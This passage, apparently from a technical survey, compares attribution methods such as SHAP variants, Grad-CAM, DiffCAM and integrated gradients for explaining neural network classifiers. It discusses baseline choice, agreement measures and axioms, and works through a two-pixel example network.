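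The ranking of the ordinary baselines depends on the data. Blurring is the best of them on chest X-rays but close to the worst on manometry. A black baseline does well on brain scans, probably in part because the area around the head is also black and so automatically gets zero attribution. Restricting the background set to healthy images made almost no difference.

The generated baselines did best on all three, partly because of how they are made. A healthy version of the same scan differs from the original mainly around the disease, so pixels elsewhere get little attribution whether or not the classifier relies on them. Geiger and colleagues also restricted a map to the marked region and removed pixels in the order it gave. If the classifier relied on that region alone, its confidence should have fallen quickly, but this did not happen on any of the three datasets. They could not tell whether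 the classifier was using other parts of the scan or whether the edits had made its output unreliable. The results therefore show that the generated baselines produce maps that better match medical knowledge, but not that those maps better match what the classifier uses.

### The size and make-up of the background set

The SHAP documentation says that 100 background images give DeepExplainer, its version of DeepSHAP, a good estimate of the expected values, and 1,000 a very good one. It advises against using the whole training set because that would take too much computation. Using 1,000 images instead of 100 takes ten times as long but reduces the sampling error only to about a third of its previous size.

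Suppose half the images in a large collection of baselines are black and half are (2, 0). For wiring A, the left pixel's attribution is 3 with a black baseline and 0 with a (2, 0) baseline, so its standard deviation across the collection is 1.5. The standard error of the average attribution is 0.15 with 100 random baselines and about 0.05 with 1,000.

A larger sample of baseline images makes the estimated attributions more precise, but it cannot correct a badly chosen collection. If a fraction p of the images is black and the rest are (2, 0), the exact attributions are (3p, 2p − 4). A collection that is 90% black gives (2.7, −2.2), and one that is 10% black gives (0.3, −3.8). The most important pixel changes from the left one to the right one, and more sampling would not expose an error because both results are correct for their collections.

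The make-up of a background set for an image classifier includes the share of each class, the cameras or hospitals the images came from, and their brightness. If the network responds to differences between scanners, a background set from one hospital can make traces of another hospital's scanner look like evidence of disease. Comparing maps made with two separate random samples from the same collection as backgrounds shows whether the set is large enough. Testing whether the conclusion depends on the set's make-up requires a second collection, chosen by different criteria.

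### Two ways to fill in missing pixels

There are two ways to fill in missing pixels from a background set. The interventional approach copies values from a background image regardless of what the visible pixels show. The conditional approach uses only values that are plausible given the visible pixels. If the visible half of a picture shows the front of a dog, the interventional approach may add the back of a bus, while the conditional approach adds the back of a dog.

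DeepSHAP approximates interventional SHAP values, which use baselines chosen without regard to the image. GradientSHAP chooses its baselines the same way, but it blends each one with the image instead of replacing some of the image's pixels with the baseline's. The SHAP documentation describes averaging over background samples as an approximation of conditional expectations. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the interventional and conditional approaches give the same result when features are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent.

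Suppose every image has two pixels, half the images are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and a network's score is the value of the left pixel. For the image (1, 1), the interventional Shapley values are 0.5 for the left pixel and 0 for the right. The conditional Shapley values are 0.25 for each pixel, because anyone who knows the right pixel also knows the left one, and therefore the score.

The main objection to the conditional approach is that it can give credit to a pixel the network never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a fairness check. Conditional attributions can make a sensitive feature look influential even if the model ignores it, because the feature is correlated with one the model does use.

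They also show that the conditional approach can fail when data are sparse. If each of an input's values appears nowhere else in the dataset, knowing any one of them identifies the input. The first feature added then explains the entire difference from the average, whichever feature it is, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution. Counting similar values as matches can help, but their results changed with how similar the values had to be. For images, a conditional method usually needs a second model to generate plausible missing pixels, and that model's errors affect the explanation.

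The objection to the interventional approach is that the network has to score impossible images, such as the dog with the back of a bus, and its response to them may reveal little about how it handles real photographs. Sturmfels and colleagues connect this to a wider debate about whether explanations should be true to the model or true to the data. The interventional approach seems better for finding out which pixels a network uses, since it never credits a pixel that the network ignores. The conditional approach suits questions about which parts of an image carry information about the prediction, even if the network uses other parts to get that information.

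### Grad-CAM, and adding a reference group with DiffCAM

Grad-CAM takes no baseline, so there is no background set to choose or report. Its map needs only the image, the network, a class and a layer, so a dark melanoma can receive heat as long as the layer's filters respond to it. The drawback is that the user can't ask why the network classified the image as a melanoma rather than a harmless mole without explaining a different score, such as the difference between the two logits.

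In Grad-CAM, zero activation still acts as a kind of reference point, because an inactive channel adds nothing to the map. If the network recognises a class partly by the absence of a pattern, the map does not highlight that absence. Black pixels similarly receive no attribution when the baseline is black, but the user can choose a different baseline, whereas Grad-CAM's reference point is fixed.

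Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, replace Grad-CAM's gradients with a comparison to a group of reference images. They average each of the last convolutional layer's feature maps over its cells, which gives one number per channel, and calculate the channel weights as

w = S⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of channel averages for the image, μ is the mean of these lists over the reference group, and S is a matrix that records how the channels vary within the group. Roughly, a channel gets a large weight if the image differs from the group in that channel by more than the group's members differ from each other. The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, as in Grad-CAM.

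The reference group determines what the map explains. Comparing the image with all the other classes gives a general explanation of its class, while comparing it with a single other class shows why it does not belong to that class. Comparing it with images from its own class shows what is unusual about it. Li and colleagues used same-class references for handwritten zeros that a network had misread, and the maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray marks.

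In DiffCAM, the reference group affects only the channel weights, so a pixel does not get zero heat just because it matches a baseline. But DiffCAM is still limited to one weight per channel, like Grad-CAM. In wiring A, the channel average is 3 for the image (2, 4), and 0 and 1 for the references (0, 0) and (2, 0). Leaving out the small constant that Li and colleagues add to S for stability, the weight is (3 − 0.5)/0.5 = 5 and the map is (10, 20). The right pixel still gets twice as much heat as the left.

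DiffCAM's formula does not include the class score, so it can explain networks that have no classes. For a classifier, its map shows how the image's features differ from the group's, whether or not the final layer uses that difference. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether students pass a language test, mainly from their writing. For a student who failed with good writing and poor reading, they argue that reading is the better explanation, because that is where the student differs from those who passed. This describes the student reasonably well, but it is a less direct account of what the model is sensitive to.

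On 500 ImageNet images, DiffCAM's maps matched the boxes around objects better than Grad-CAM's did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DiffCAM scored 0.741 and Grad-CAM 0.727 for ResNet-50, and they scored 0.794 and 0.726 for Inception-v3. LayerCAM, which has no reference group, scored almost the same as DiffCAM (0.738 and 0.792), so the comparison with other images added little on these images. It may add more in medicine, where healthy patients are a natural reference group. On chest X-rays with pneumonia, DiffCAM scored 0.492, Grad-CAM 0.467 and LayerCAM 0.366.

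## How far the maps disagree in measured comparisons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 routinely applied several attribution methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. A different set of top features counted as a conflict for 21 of them, a different sign for 19, a different order among the top features for 18, and a different order among particular features they cared about for 16. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods are not directly comparable.

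### Measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest takes the k features with the largest attributions in each map, ignoring their signs, and computes the share that the two lists have in common:

feature agreement = |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / k

Here T(a) and T(b) are the two lists. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement requires the same sign instead, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign.

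The other two measures use the order of a whole set of features. Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) is 1 if two maps rank the features identically, −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Pairwise rank agreement is the share p of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order. Many studies instead report Kendall's τ, which equals 2p − 1 when there are no ties, so a τ of 0.5 means that the maps agree on three quarters of the pairs.

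Intersection over union (IoU) is a common measure of how much two heatmaps overlap. A threshold turns each map into a set of marked pixels, and the IoU is the number of pixels marked in both maps divided by the number marked in at least one.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give. Two random maps that each mark half of the image have an IoU of about 0.33. If each marks a fifth of the image, the IoU is about 0.11. Lists of top features have the same problem. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on COMPAS, one of their datasets, which describes criminal defendants by only seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. This may partly explain why it was slightly higher than most of the other measures on this dataset.

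### Thresholds, absolute values and rescaling

In wiring A of the two-pixel network, Grad-CAM gives (2, 4) for the image (2, 4). With enough draws, GradientSHAP gives (3, −2) for a black baseline and (1.5, −3) for a background set of the black image and (2, 0). The table compares each GradientSHAP map with the Grad-CAM map:

| Agreement with Grad-CAM | Black baseline | Two baselines |
|---|---|---|
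| Feature agreement, k = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign agreement, k = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation, signed values | −1 | −1 |
| Rank correlation, absolute values | −1 | 1 |

With two baselines, taking absolute values changes the correlation from −1 to 1. Rescaling to run from 0 to 1 then turns both the absolute values (1.5, 3) and the Grad-CAM values (2, 4) into (0, 1), so the two heatmaps look identical. But GradientSHAP's −3 means that the right pixel lowered the score, while a positive Grad-CAM value is supposed to mark evidence for the class.

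Thresholding can also make two maps disagree when they rank the pixels identically. Suppose one map has the values 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another has their squares, 1, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 marks two pixels in the first map and one in the second, for an IoU of 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 marks three and two, for an IoU of 0.67. Marking the top two pixels in each map gives an IoU of 1. Marking a fixed share of the pixels avoids this problem, but it forces a concentrated map and a diffuse one to cover the same area.

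### Grad-CAM against SHAP and LIME

Sarpong and Commey propose several checks before reporting that two methods disagree. Both methods should explain the same output and score units of the same size. The next step is to compare their baselines and how they fill in missing features, and to measure each method's approximation error against a longer run. Only a difference that remains when all of these match counts as a substantive disagreement.

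In comparisons of Grad-CAM with SHAP, the two methods usually score different units, because Grad-CAM scores the cells of a late layer rather than input pixels. They can't share a baseline either, because Grad-CAM has none. The results are still useful for choosing between the two maps, but they don't show that either method is wrong.

*Choose Your Explanation* (Tempel, Groos and colleagues, 2024) compared Grad-CAM with the SHAP library's DeepExplainer on graph networks that recognise movements from the positions of points on the body. One network classified everyday actions from 19 points, and the other checked infants for signs of cerebral palsy using 29. The two methods ranked the body points differently for both networks. At one moment in a video of someone picking something up, DeepExplainer put more weight on the head and shoulders, and Grad-CAM on the left limbs. But for one infant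 with cerebral palsy, DeepExplainer and Grad-CAM at one of the two layers tested both gave their highest values to the knees.

Grad-CAM maps from different layers of the same network hardly agreed. Tempel and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between Grad-CAM values from a late attention layer and those from other layers. For layers in the branches that process the inputs separately, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.16. Even another layer in the main branch, where the network has already merged its inputs, reached only 0.24 on the action data and −0.13 on the infant data. Any measured gap between SHAP and Grad-CAM is therefore specific to the layer used for Grad-CAM.

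They also tested the rankings by disturbing the network's connections at the body points that each method ranked highest. With either method, this reduced performance more than disturbing randomly chosen points. On the action data, Grad-CAM's ranking lowered accuracy more than SHAP's in all three classes tested, although SHAP's lowered it as much or more for the first few points. On the infant data, performance fell steadily with SHAP's ranking, but with Grad-CAM's ranking from one layer it fell sharply after four points. Grad-CAM's ranking from the attention layer gave erratic results because, in that network, the layer picks out moments in time and activates all the body points together.

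Tempel and colleagues caution that this test may favour Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes its gradients at the body points inside the network, where the test also intervenes, while SHAP values describe the inputs relative to a reference set. The researchers also averaged the action scores over whole videos, which can hide a body point that matters only briefly. The result is therefore modest evidence that Grad-CAM shows which points matter in those layers, and weaker evidence about the inputs.

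The methods differed much more clearly in computing time. On the action data, Grad-CAM took 0.06 hours and DeepExplainer took 3.22 hours. That 3.22 hours covers only one of five passes, each using 20 of the 100 background samples, so the full explanation would take about 16 hours. But SHAP gives separate values for four kinds of input, such as position and velocity, which are already combined in the late layers that Grad-CAM uses.

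Somani and Prasad measured how much different methods' maps of photographs overlapped for their fixed ResNet-50. One of the methods was LIME, which divides the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), hides random sets of them and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. On PASCAL VOC, the intersection over union (IoU) between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4, and other pairs of methods overlapped similarly little. An IoU of 0.4 is close to chance if each map marks half the image, but well above chance if each marks a fifth. Both maps tended to match the object better than they matched each other. The average IoU with the object's outline was 0.70 for Grad-CAM and 0.46 for LIME.

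Differences in shape probably account for some of the disagreement between maps. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth blobs, while a LIME map consists of whole superpixels whose borders tend to follow edges in the image. The two maps would not overlap perfectly even if they highlighted the same part of the image.

Somani and Prasad treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability, reasoning that a region highlighted by several methods is likely to be meaningful. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes. But *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that methods can agree closely and all be wrong. In wiring A, for example, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM agree perfectly, but both put the most heat on the wrong pixel.

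### Methods that score the same unit

Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Over superpixels taken from PASCAL VOC's object outlines, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and agreed on the top features and their signs 92% of the time. Over individual pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend heavily on granularity.

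Scoring superpixels instead of pixels may affect how well the maps agree, but the experiment changed the methods along with the unit. LIME and Kernel SHAP are similar because both fit a linear model to the scores of images with some superpixels hidden. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad differ more, because only integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from a baseline. This multiplication also divided the methods on COMPAS, where they all scored the same seven features. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. To isolate the effect of granularity, one could sum the integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps separately within each superpixel and recalculate the correlation between them.

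In a news article classifier that treats each word as a feature, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict because it counts a word only if it has exactly the same position in both lists. When order is ignored, plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input shared 61% of their top 11 words.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) compares only methods whose maps have similar granularity, using networks that detect malaria in images of blood cells. It compares Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, and integrated gradients with GradientSHAP (run with the SHAP library). Grad-CAM and Score-CAM differed in connected regions, which lay near the parasite's outer boundary in EfficientNet-B0 and inside the parasite in ResNet-18. Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP differed in dots scattered across the whole image, which formed no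 region a doctor could examine.

Their method shows where two maps differ, but not by how much. They rescale both maps to run from 0 to 1, subtract one from the other, and mark the pixels where the absolute difference is more than one standard deviation above its mean. If every difference were ten times smaller, they would mark the same pixels. The baselines also differ in the integrated gradients comparison, because integrated gradients uses one reference image and GradientSHAP averages over a background set. The dots could come from the different baselines, from sampling error, or from the speckle that both methods produce.

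In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) used several methods to rank 19 electrodes by their importance to a network that detects depression from brain activity. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients appeared to agree closely, with a Kendall's τ of 0.93, which means they ordered only about 6 of the 171 pairs of electrodes differently. Kendall's τ between DeepSHAP and the other methods was only 0.36 to 0.44.

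But the 0.93 is doubtful evidence about Grad-CAM. Šarčević and Frid note that Grad-CAM locates moments in time and can't attribute importance precisely to electrodes, so they supplemented it with the input multiplied by its gradient. If the electrode ranking came from that supplement, the comparison was between two closely related gradient methods. DeepSHAP's low agreement may be due to its baselines, which were 40 random training samples, while integrated gradients used a zero signal or random noise. The two methods may also have been applied to different recordings. Integrated gradients was applied only to those the network had correctly classified as positive, and Šarčević and Frid don't describe this restriction for DeepSHAP. All the rankings use absolute values averaged over time and people, so they don't show any disagreement about signs or timing.

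### DeepSHAP or DeepLIFT against GradientSHAP

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP both score individual inputs and accept the same background set. A comparison of the two can therefore match everything that Sarpong and Commey ask to be matched, except how each method fills in missing features.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested GradientSHAP alongside DeepLIFT, the method DeepSHAP builds on. Their network helps sleep specialists find arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. They ran both methods on one arousal, with the same baselines, and compared the attributions for each recorded signal at each moment.

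The two methods largely agreed on which signals mattered, with a correlation of 0.93 between their rankings. Both put muscle activity, breathing movements of the abdomen, and movements of the left eye in the top three. They agreed much less on when each signal mattered. The rank correlation over time was weak for most signals and reached a moderate level only for the abdominal signal. The pulse was DeepLIFT's second most important signal across the whole dataset, but in this event the two methods agreed least on its timing.

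The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The signal ranking sums each signal's positive attributions over time, so their timing doesn't affect it. The correlation over time uses every moment, including the many with attributions near zero, and rank correlation gives the order of those moments as much weight as the order of the peaks. GradientSHAP's random draws may also have weakened the correlation, especially if Kraft and colleagues kept Captum's default of five. Because the comparison covers a single event from one patient, we can't tell how typical the result is. In an image, the equivalent would be two maps that assign similar total attribution to the polyp but highlight different pixels inside it.

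Older studies of text classifiers found little agreement. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and several other methods on two kinds of network, and in most cases none of them agreed. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports an average Kendall's τ of 0.04 between GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP for DistilBERT, a small transformer, on sentences from film reviews. This means the two methods put about 52% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

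That average has a standard deviation of 0.19, so the rankings were mildly similar for some sentences and mildly opposed for others. DeepSHAP agreed more closely with DeepLIFT, with a τ of 0.45. Both use the same backward rules but different baselines, which suggests that baselines alone can change the order of many words. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, τ was 0.48 between GradientSHAP and integrated gradients, but only 0.22 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

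That last figure is far from earlier findings. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported a very high correlation between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and concluded that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients well and runs faster. Its networks predate transformers, which contain operations that DeepLIFT's standard rules do not cover. The 2017 conclusion may well still hold for a plain convolutional classifier, but it is not safe to assume that it holds for a vision transformer.

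There are few published figures for how closely DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP agree on the same image classifier. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, with ImageNet and three collections of medical images. They averaged the pixel values within patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives every method the same unit. But they wanted to combine ten methods into one ranking, so they report how well the combination works rather than how far any two methods differ. Averaging the ten did not help on ImageNet. When they masked the top 20 patches for ResNet-18, the average scored 0.37 and the best single method 0.34, where lower is better.

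Other studies compare the methods' scores on quality tests, which don't show whether the maps match, because two methods can score equally badly while highlighting different parts of an input. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) found very similar average scores for DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT, but on most of its metrics DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet pictures. DeepLIFT won more often on handwritten digits. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP both scored worse than integrated gradients on four text datasets.

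### When the method changes a conclusion about the network

Disagreement between maps matters in practice when researchers use them to compare networks. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much each network's maps changed between two stages of training. Only the final layers had been trained on X-rays at the earlier stage, and the rest of the network had been too by the later one. They made the maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, neither of which has a baseline, and applied both methods to the same kind of layer. They included only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so that changed predictions would not affect the results.

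The table gives the IoU of the early and late maps at a threshold of 0.2, and the ordinary correlation between their values. Higher numbers mean that the maps changed less:

| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

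Judged by IoU, InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 was with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks changed places, and ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. The difference between methods was much larger for some diseases. For X-rays showing COVID-19, InceptionV3's IoU fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

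Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. Their correlations suggest that the measure of agreement should be named too. ResNet50V2 is the most stable network with both methods when judged by correlation, but the least stable when judged by IoU. InceptionV3 with LayerCAM has the highest IoU in the table and the lowest correlation. One likely reason is that the low threshold can mark most of a diffuse map, so two such maps overlap heavily even when their hottest points are far apart.

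## Why methods applied to one model give different answers

Two maps of a full-size image usually differ in several settings at once, which makes it hard to tell which setting caused them to disagree. In the two-pixel network we can change one setting at a time. The table collects its attributions (left pixel, right pixel) for the image (2, 4), which has a class score of 1:

| Method and settings | Wiring A | Wiring B |
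|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP, black baseline, many draws | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| The same with 5 draws, one possible result | (1.2, −0.8) | (1.2, −0.8) |
| The same with many draws, absolute values | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| GradientSHAP, baselines black and (2, 0) | (1.5, −3) | (1.5, −3) |
| GradientSHAP, bright baseline (5, 5) | (−9, 1) | (−9, 1) |
| GradientSHAP on the first layer, black baseline | (3, −2) | (5, −4) |
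| Exact Shapley values, black baseline | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| DeepSHAP, black baseline | (3, −2) | (5, −4) |
| DeepSHAP, baselines black and (2, 0) | (1.5, −3) | (2.5, −4) |
| HiResCAM, before ReLU | (6, −4) | (5, −4) |
| Grad-CAM | (2, 4) | (0, 0) |

GradientSHAP can also score the activations of a hidden layer instead of the pixels. In that case, it follows a straight line between the layer's activations for the baseline and those for the image.

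In wiring B, moving to the first layer is enough to change (3, −2) to (5, −4), which is also DeepSHAP's answer. The activations run from (0, 0) to (5, 4), so the left one is always larger and the outer ReLU stays on. The gradient is therefore the same all along the line, and it makes no difference that HiResCAM uses only the gradient at the image. Grad-CAM averages the two cells' gradients, 1 and −1, to zero, so its map is blank.

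In wiring A, the steps from GradientSHAP to Grad-CAM have different effects. Moving to the first layer changes nothing. Using only the gradient at the image doubles the values to (6, −4), because the gradient was zero on half of the line. Averaging over the cells then gives (2, 4). So the two methods disagree for partly different reasons in two networks that compute the same function.

The baseline matters most in the GradientSHAP rows, since a bright baseline reverses the sign of both values. Drawing too few samples shrinks both values in this example, and taking absolute values hides that the right pixel lowers the score.

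Granularity doesn't cause the disagreement here, because each cell covers exactly one pixel. If we merge the two pixels into a single feature, every complete method with a black baseline gives that feature an attribution of 1 in both wirings. Larger units can remove a disagreement, but only because the methods no longer divide the score within each unit.

### A protocol for finding the cause

Sarpong and Commey propose three checks for two methods that disagree about a prediction:

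1. Make sure that both methods explain the same number, such as the same logit, and score units of the same size.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat missing features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.

Only if the methods match on all three do they count as substantively disagreeing.

Grad-CAM and GradientSHAP normally fail the first check because Grad-CAM scores cells and GradientSHAP scores pixels. A user can bring them closer by running GradientSHAP on Grad-CAM's layer, with zero activations as the baseline, and summing the channels in each cell. At the output of ResNet-50's final block, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so both methods then give the same map, apart from Grad-CAM's ReLU. If Asare and colleagues took their Grad-CAM maps from that layer, their two maps differ only because of the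 layer, the baseline, sampling error and the ReLU.

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP pass the first two checks in wiring B if both use a black baseline. GradientSHAP stays at (3, −2) with more draws. DeepSHAP has no number of draws to increase, so it has to be compared with the exact Shapley values, which show that each of its attributions is off by 2. This disagreement is approximation error. The third check is much harder for DeepSHAP on a full-size image, because nobody can compute exact Shapley values for 50,000 pixels.

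For the slightly darker image (2, 3), GradientSHAP converges to (4, −2), while the exact Shapley values are (3.5, −1.5). Both methods explain the same score with the same baseline, and neither result contains an error, so following the protocol does not remove this disagreement.

Sarpong and Commey also state a stricter principle, that a disagreement tells us about the model only to the extent that the methods share their treatment of missing features, baseline, path and way of altering the input. Taken literally, this leaves very few disagreements to learn from, because two exact methods that share all of these are usually the same method. But the disagreement on (2, 3) does show that the two pixels interact in the network.

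### Dividing joint effects

Suppose a class score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call a method linear if it then gives each pixel the attribution it would get from its own function alone. If the method is also complete, that attribution must equal the function's value on the image minus its average value on the baselines. Exact Shapley values and GradientSHAP with enough draws are both linear and complete, so with the same baselines they can disagree only when pixels have joint effects.

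In the two-pixel network with a black baseline, the left pixel of (2, 4) contributes 5 on its own and the right pixel contributes 0. Together they produce a score of 1, so their joint effect is 1 − 5 − 0 = −4. For (2, 3) it is 2 − 5 − 0 = −3. Each complete method adds some share of the joint effect to each pixel's own effect. The table gives the share that goes to the right pixel:

| Method | Image (2, 4) | Image (2, 3) |
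|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| GradientSHAP | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| DeepSHAP, wiring A | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| DeepSHAP, wiring B | all | all |

With the baseline (2, 0) or (5, 5), the joint effect is zero, and all of these methods agree.

Deng and colleagues (2024) apply this idea more widely, describing many attribution methods as different ways of allocating independent and interaction effects. According to Fanale, their account covers Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and Shapley values. Grad-CAM fits the idea less well, at least in terms of pixels, because its values for wiring A add up to 6 and so do not divide up the score difference of 1.

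Fanale's own framework expresses SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME as weighted averages of contributions. It leaves out standard Grad-CAM because the final ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the sum of two models' maps need not equal the map for the sum of the models. If one model gives a cell 3 and another gives it −2, their Grad-CAM maps show 3 and 0, but the map for the sum of the two models shows 1. Fanale also combines the random orders of Shapley values with the gradients of integrated gradients in a new method, GRALIS. This adds another rule for joint effects rather than a neutral one, and with Shapley weights it loses part of those effects. For the product x1 × x2, with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), the whole score of 1 is a joint effect of the two features, and GRALIS assigns only half of it to them.

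If joint effects cause much of the disagreement, a model that is closer to linear should show less of it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) trained small networks on tabular data with a penalty for disagreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the penalty, it rose from 56% to 79%. The networks lost some accuracy but still beat a linear model. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the penalty may push a network towards linear behaviour. Because the penalty works by changing the model, it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

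### Explanations as local approximations

Another account treats an attribution as a simple model fitted to the network around one input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods solve a problem of the form

g* = the linear model g that minimises E[ loss(f, g) ]

where E is an average over altered copies of the input. The methods differ in how they alter the input, which defines the neighbourhood, and in how they measure the mismatch between f and g.

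Kernel SHAP, for example, switches sets of pixels to the baseline and compares scores. For the image (2, 4), the left pixel alone scores 5 and the right pixel alone scores 0. The two coefficients must add up to 1, the score of the full image. The closest fit is 3 and −2, which are the exact Shapley values, but each differs by 2 from the score of its pixel alone.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline uses darkened copies of the image and compares gradients instead of scores. The gradient multiplied by the pixel values is (6, −4) on half of the copies and (0, 0) on the other half. The pair of numbers with the smallest average squared distance from these products is their mean, again (3, −2). For (2, 3), two thirds of the copies have a nonzero gradient, and the two fits give different results.

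Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all possible inputs. If the network is itself linear, d is zero, so the theorem doesn't imply any error.

The theorem shows that "the best explanation" has no meaning until someone specifies a neighbourhood, but it is weaker than its name suggests. The proof finds the input on which the explanation does worst and builds a neighbourhood that includes it. That input may look nothing like a photograph, so the theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails on inputs a user cares about.

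The framework covers integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and the same argument extends to GradientSHAP, because the mean still gives the best fit when the baselines vary. The framework also covers Kernel SHAP, but not DeepSHAP, which is built on DeepLIFT. Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT because an approximation of a function cannot depend on how the function is implemented.

They also exclude Grad-CAM, placing it among methods whose attributions are independent of the model. That claim is too strong, since Grad-CAM's values at ResNet-50's last layer, before Grad-CAM applies its ReLU, are the terms that the network adds up. But Grad-CAM depends on the network's internal structure, so it fails as an approximation of the whole function for the same reason as DeepLIFT.

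For continuous inputs such as pixels, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the weights of a linear model, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP instead return each weight multiplied by its input, unless the user modifies them. For a pixel with weight 3 and brightness 2, they return 6 instead of 3. The 6 is wrong for a user who wants to know how fast the score changes with brightness, but right for one who wants to know how much the pixel added to the score.

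### Whether axioms single out one method

The axioms behind Shapley values give a unique answer only after someone defines what it means for a feature to be missing, and under some definitions the axioms no longer describe the model. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. In the data, x = 1 and y is either 1 or 2, except for one very rare case with x = y = 5. That case scores 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. If missing features take their values from cases that match the known ones, knowing either feature identifies the rare case, so x and y split the difference equally and get 11.25 each. The feature x gets credit even though the model never uses it, because the axioms hold for the averages over matching cases.

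Even with a fixed baseline, reasonable axioms can favour different methods. Sundararajan and Najmi list two that sound harmless:

- **Proportionality.** If the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions should be proportional to the feature values.
- **Demand monotonicity.** If raising a feature never lowers the score, raising it should never lower its attribution.

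In the earlier example of (x1 + x2)³ with the input (5, 1), the integrated gradients values, 180 and 36, have the 5 to 1 ratio that proportionality requires, while the Shapley values, 170 and 46, do not. Shapley values do better for min(x1, x2). If x2 stays at 3 and x1 rises from 2 to 4, the minimum rises from 2 to 3 and the Shapley value of x1 rises from 1 to 1.5. The integrated gradients attribution of x1 falls from 2 to 0, because x2 is now the smaller number. Neither method has both properties, so anyone who wants both has to give one up or find a third method.

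Newer theory has not removed the need to choose. In 2025 work described by Sarpong and Commey, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found three more sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients. This strengthens the case for the straight line among path methods, but each proof assumes a particular type of method and path.

Axioms are more useful for ruling methods out. One example is a network that runs wirings A and B side by side and subtracts B's output from A's. Its score is 0 for every image, so neither pixel affects it. With a black baseline, DeepSHAP still gives the pixels of the image (2, 4) the attributions (3 − 5, −2 + 4) = (−2, 2), which pass the completeness check because they add up to 0. GradientSHAP gives both pixels 0. This example and the two wirings show that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule isn't implementation invariant, although one of Sarpong and Commey's tables lists it as such.

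### What the impossibility theorems prove

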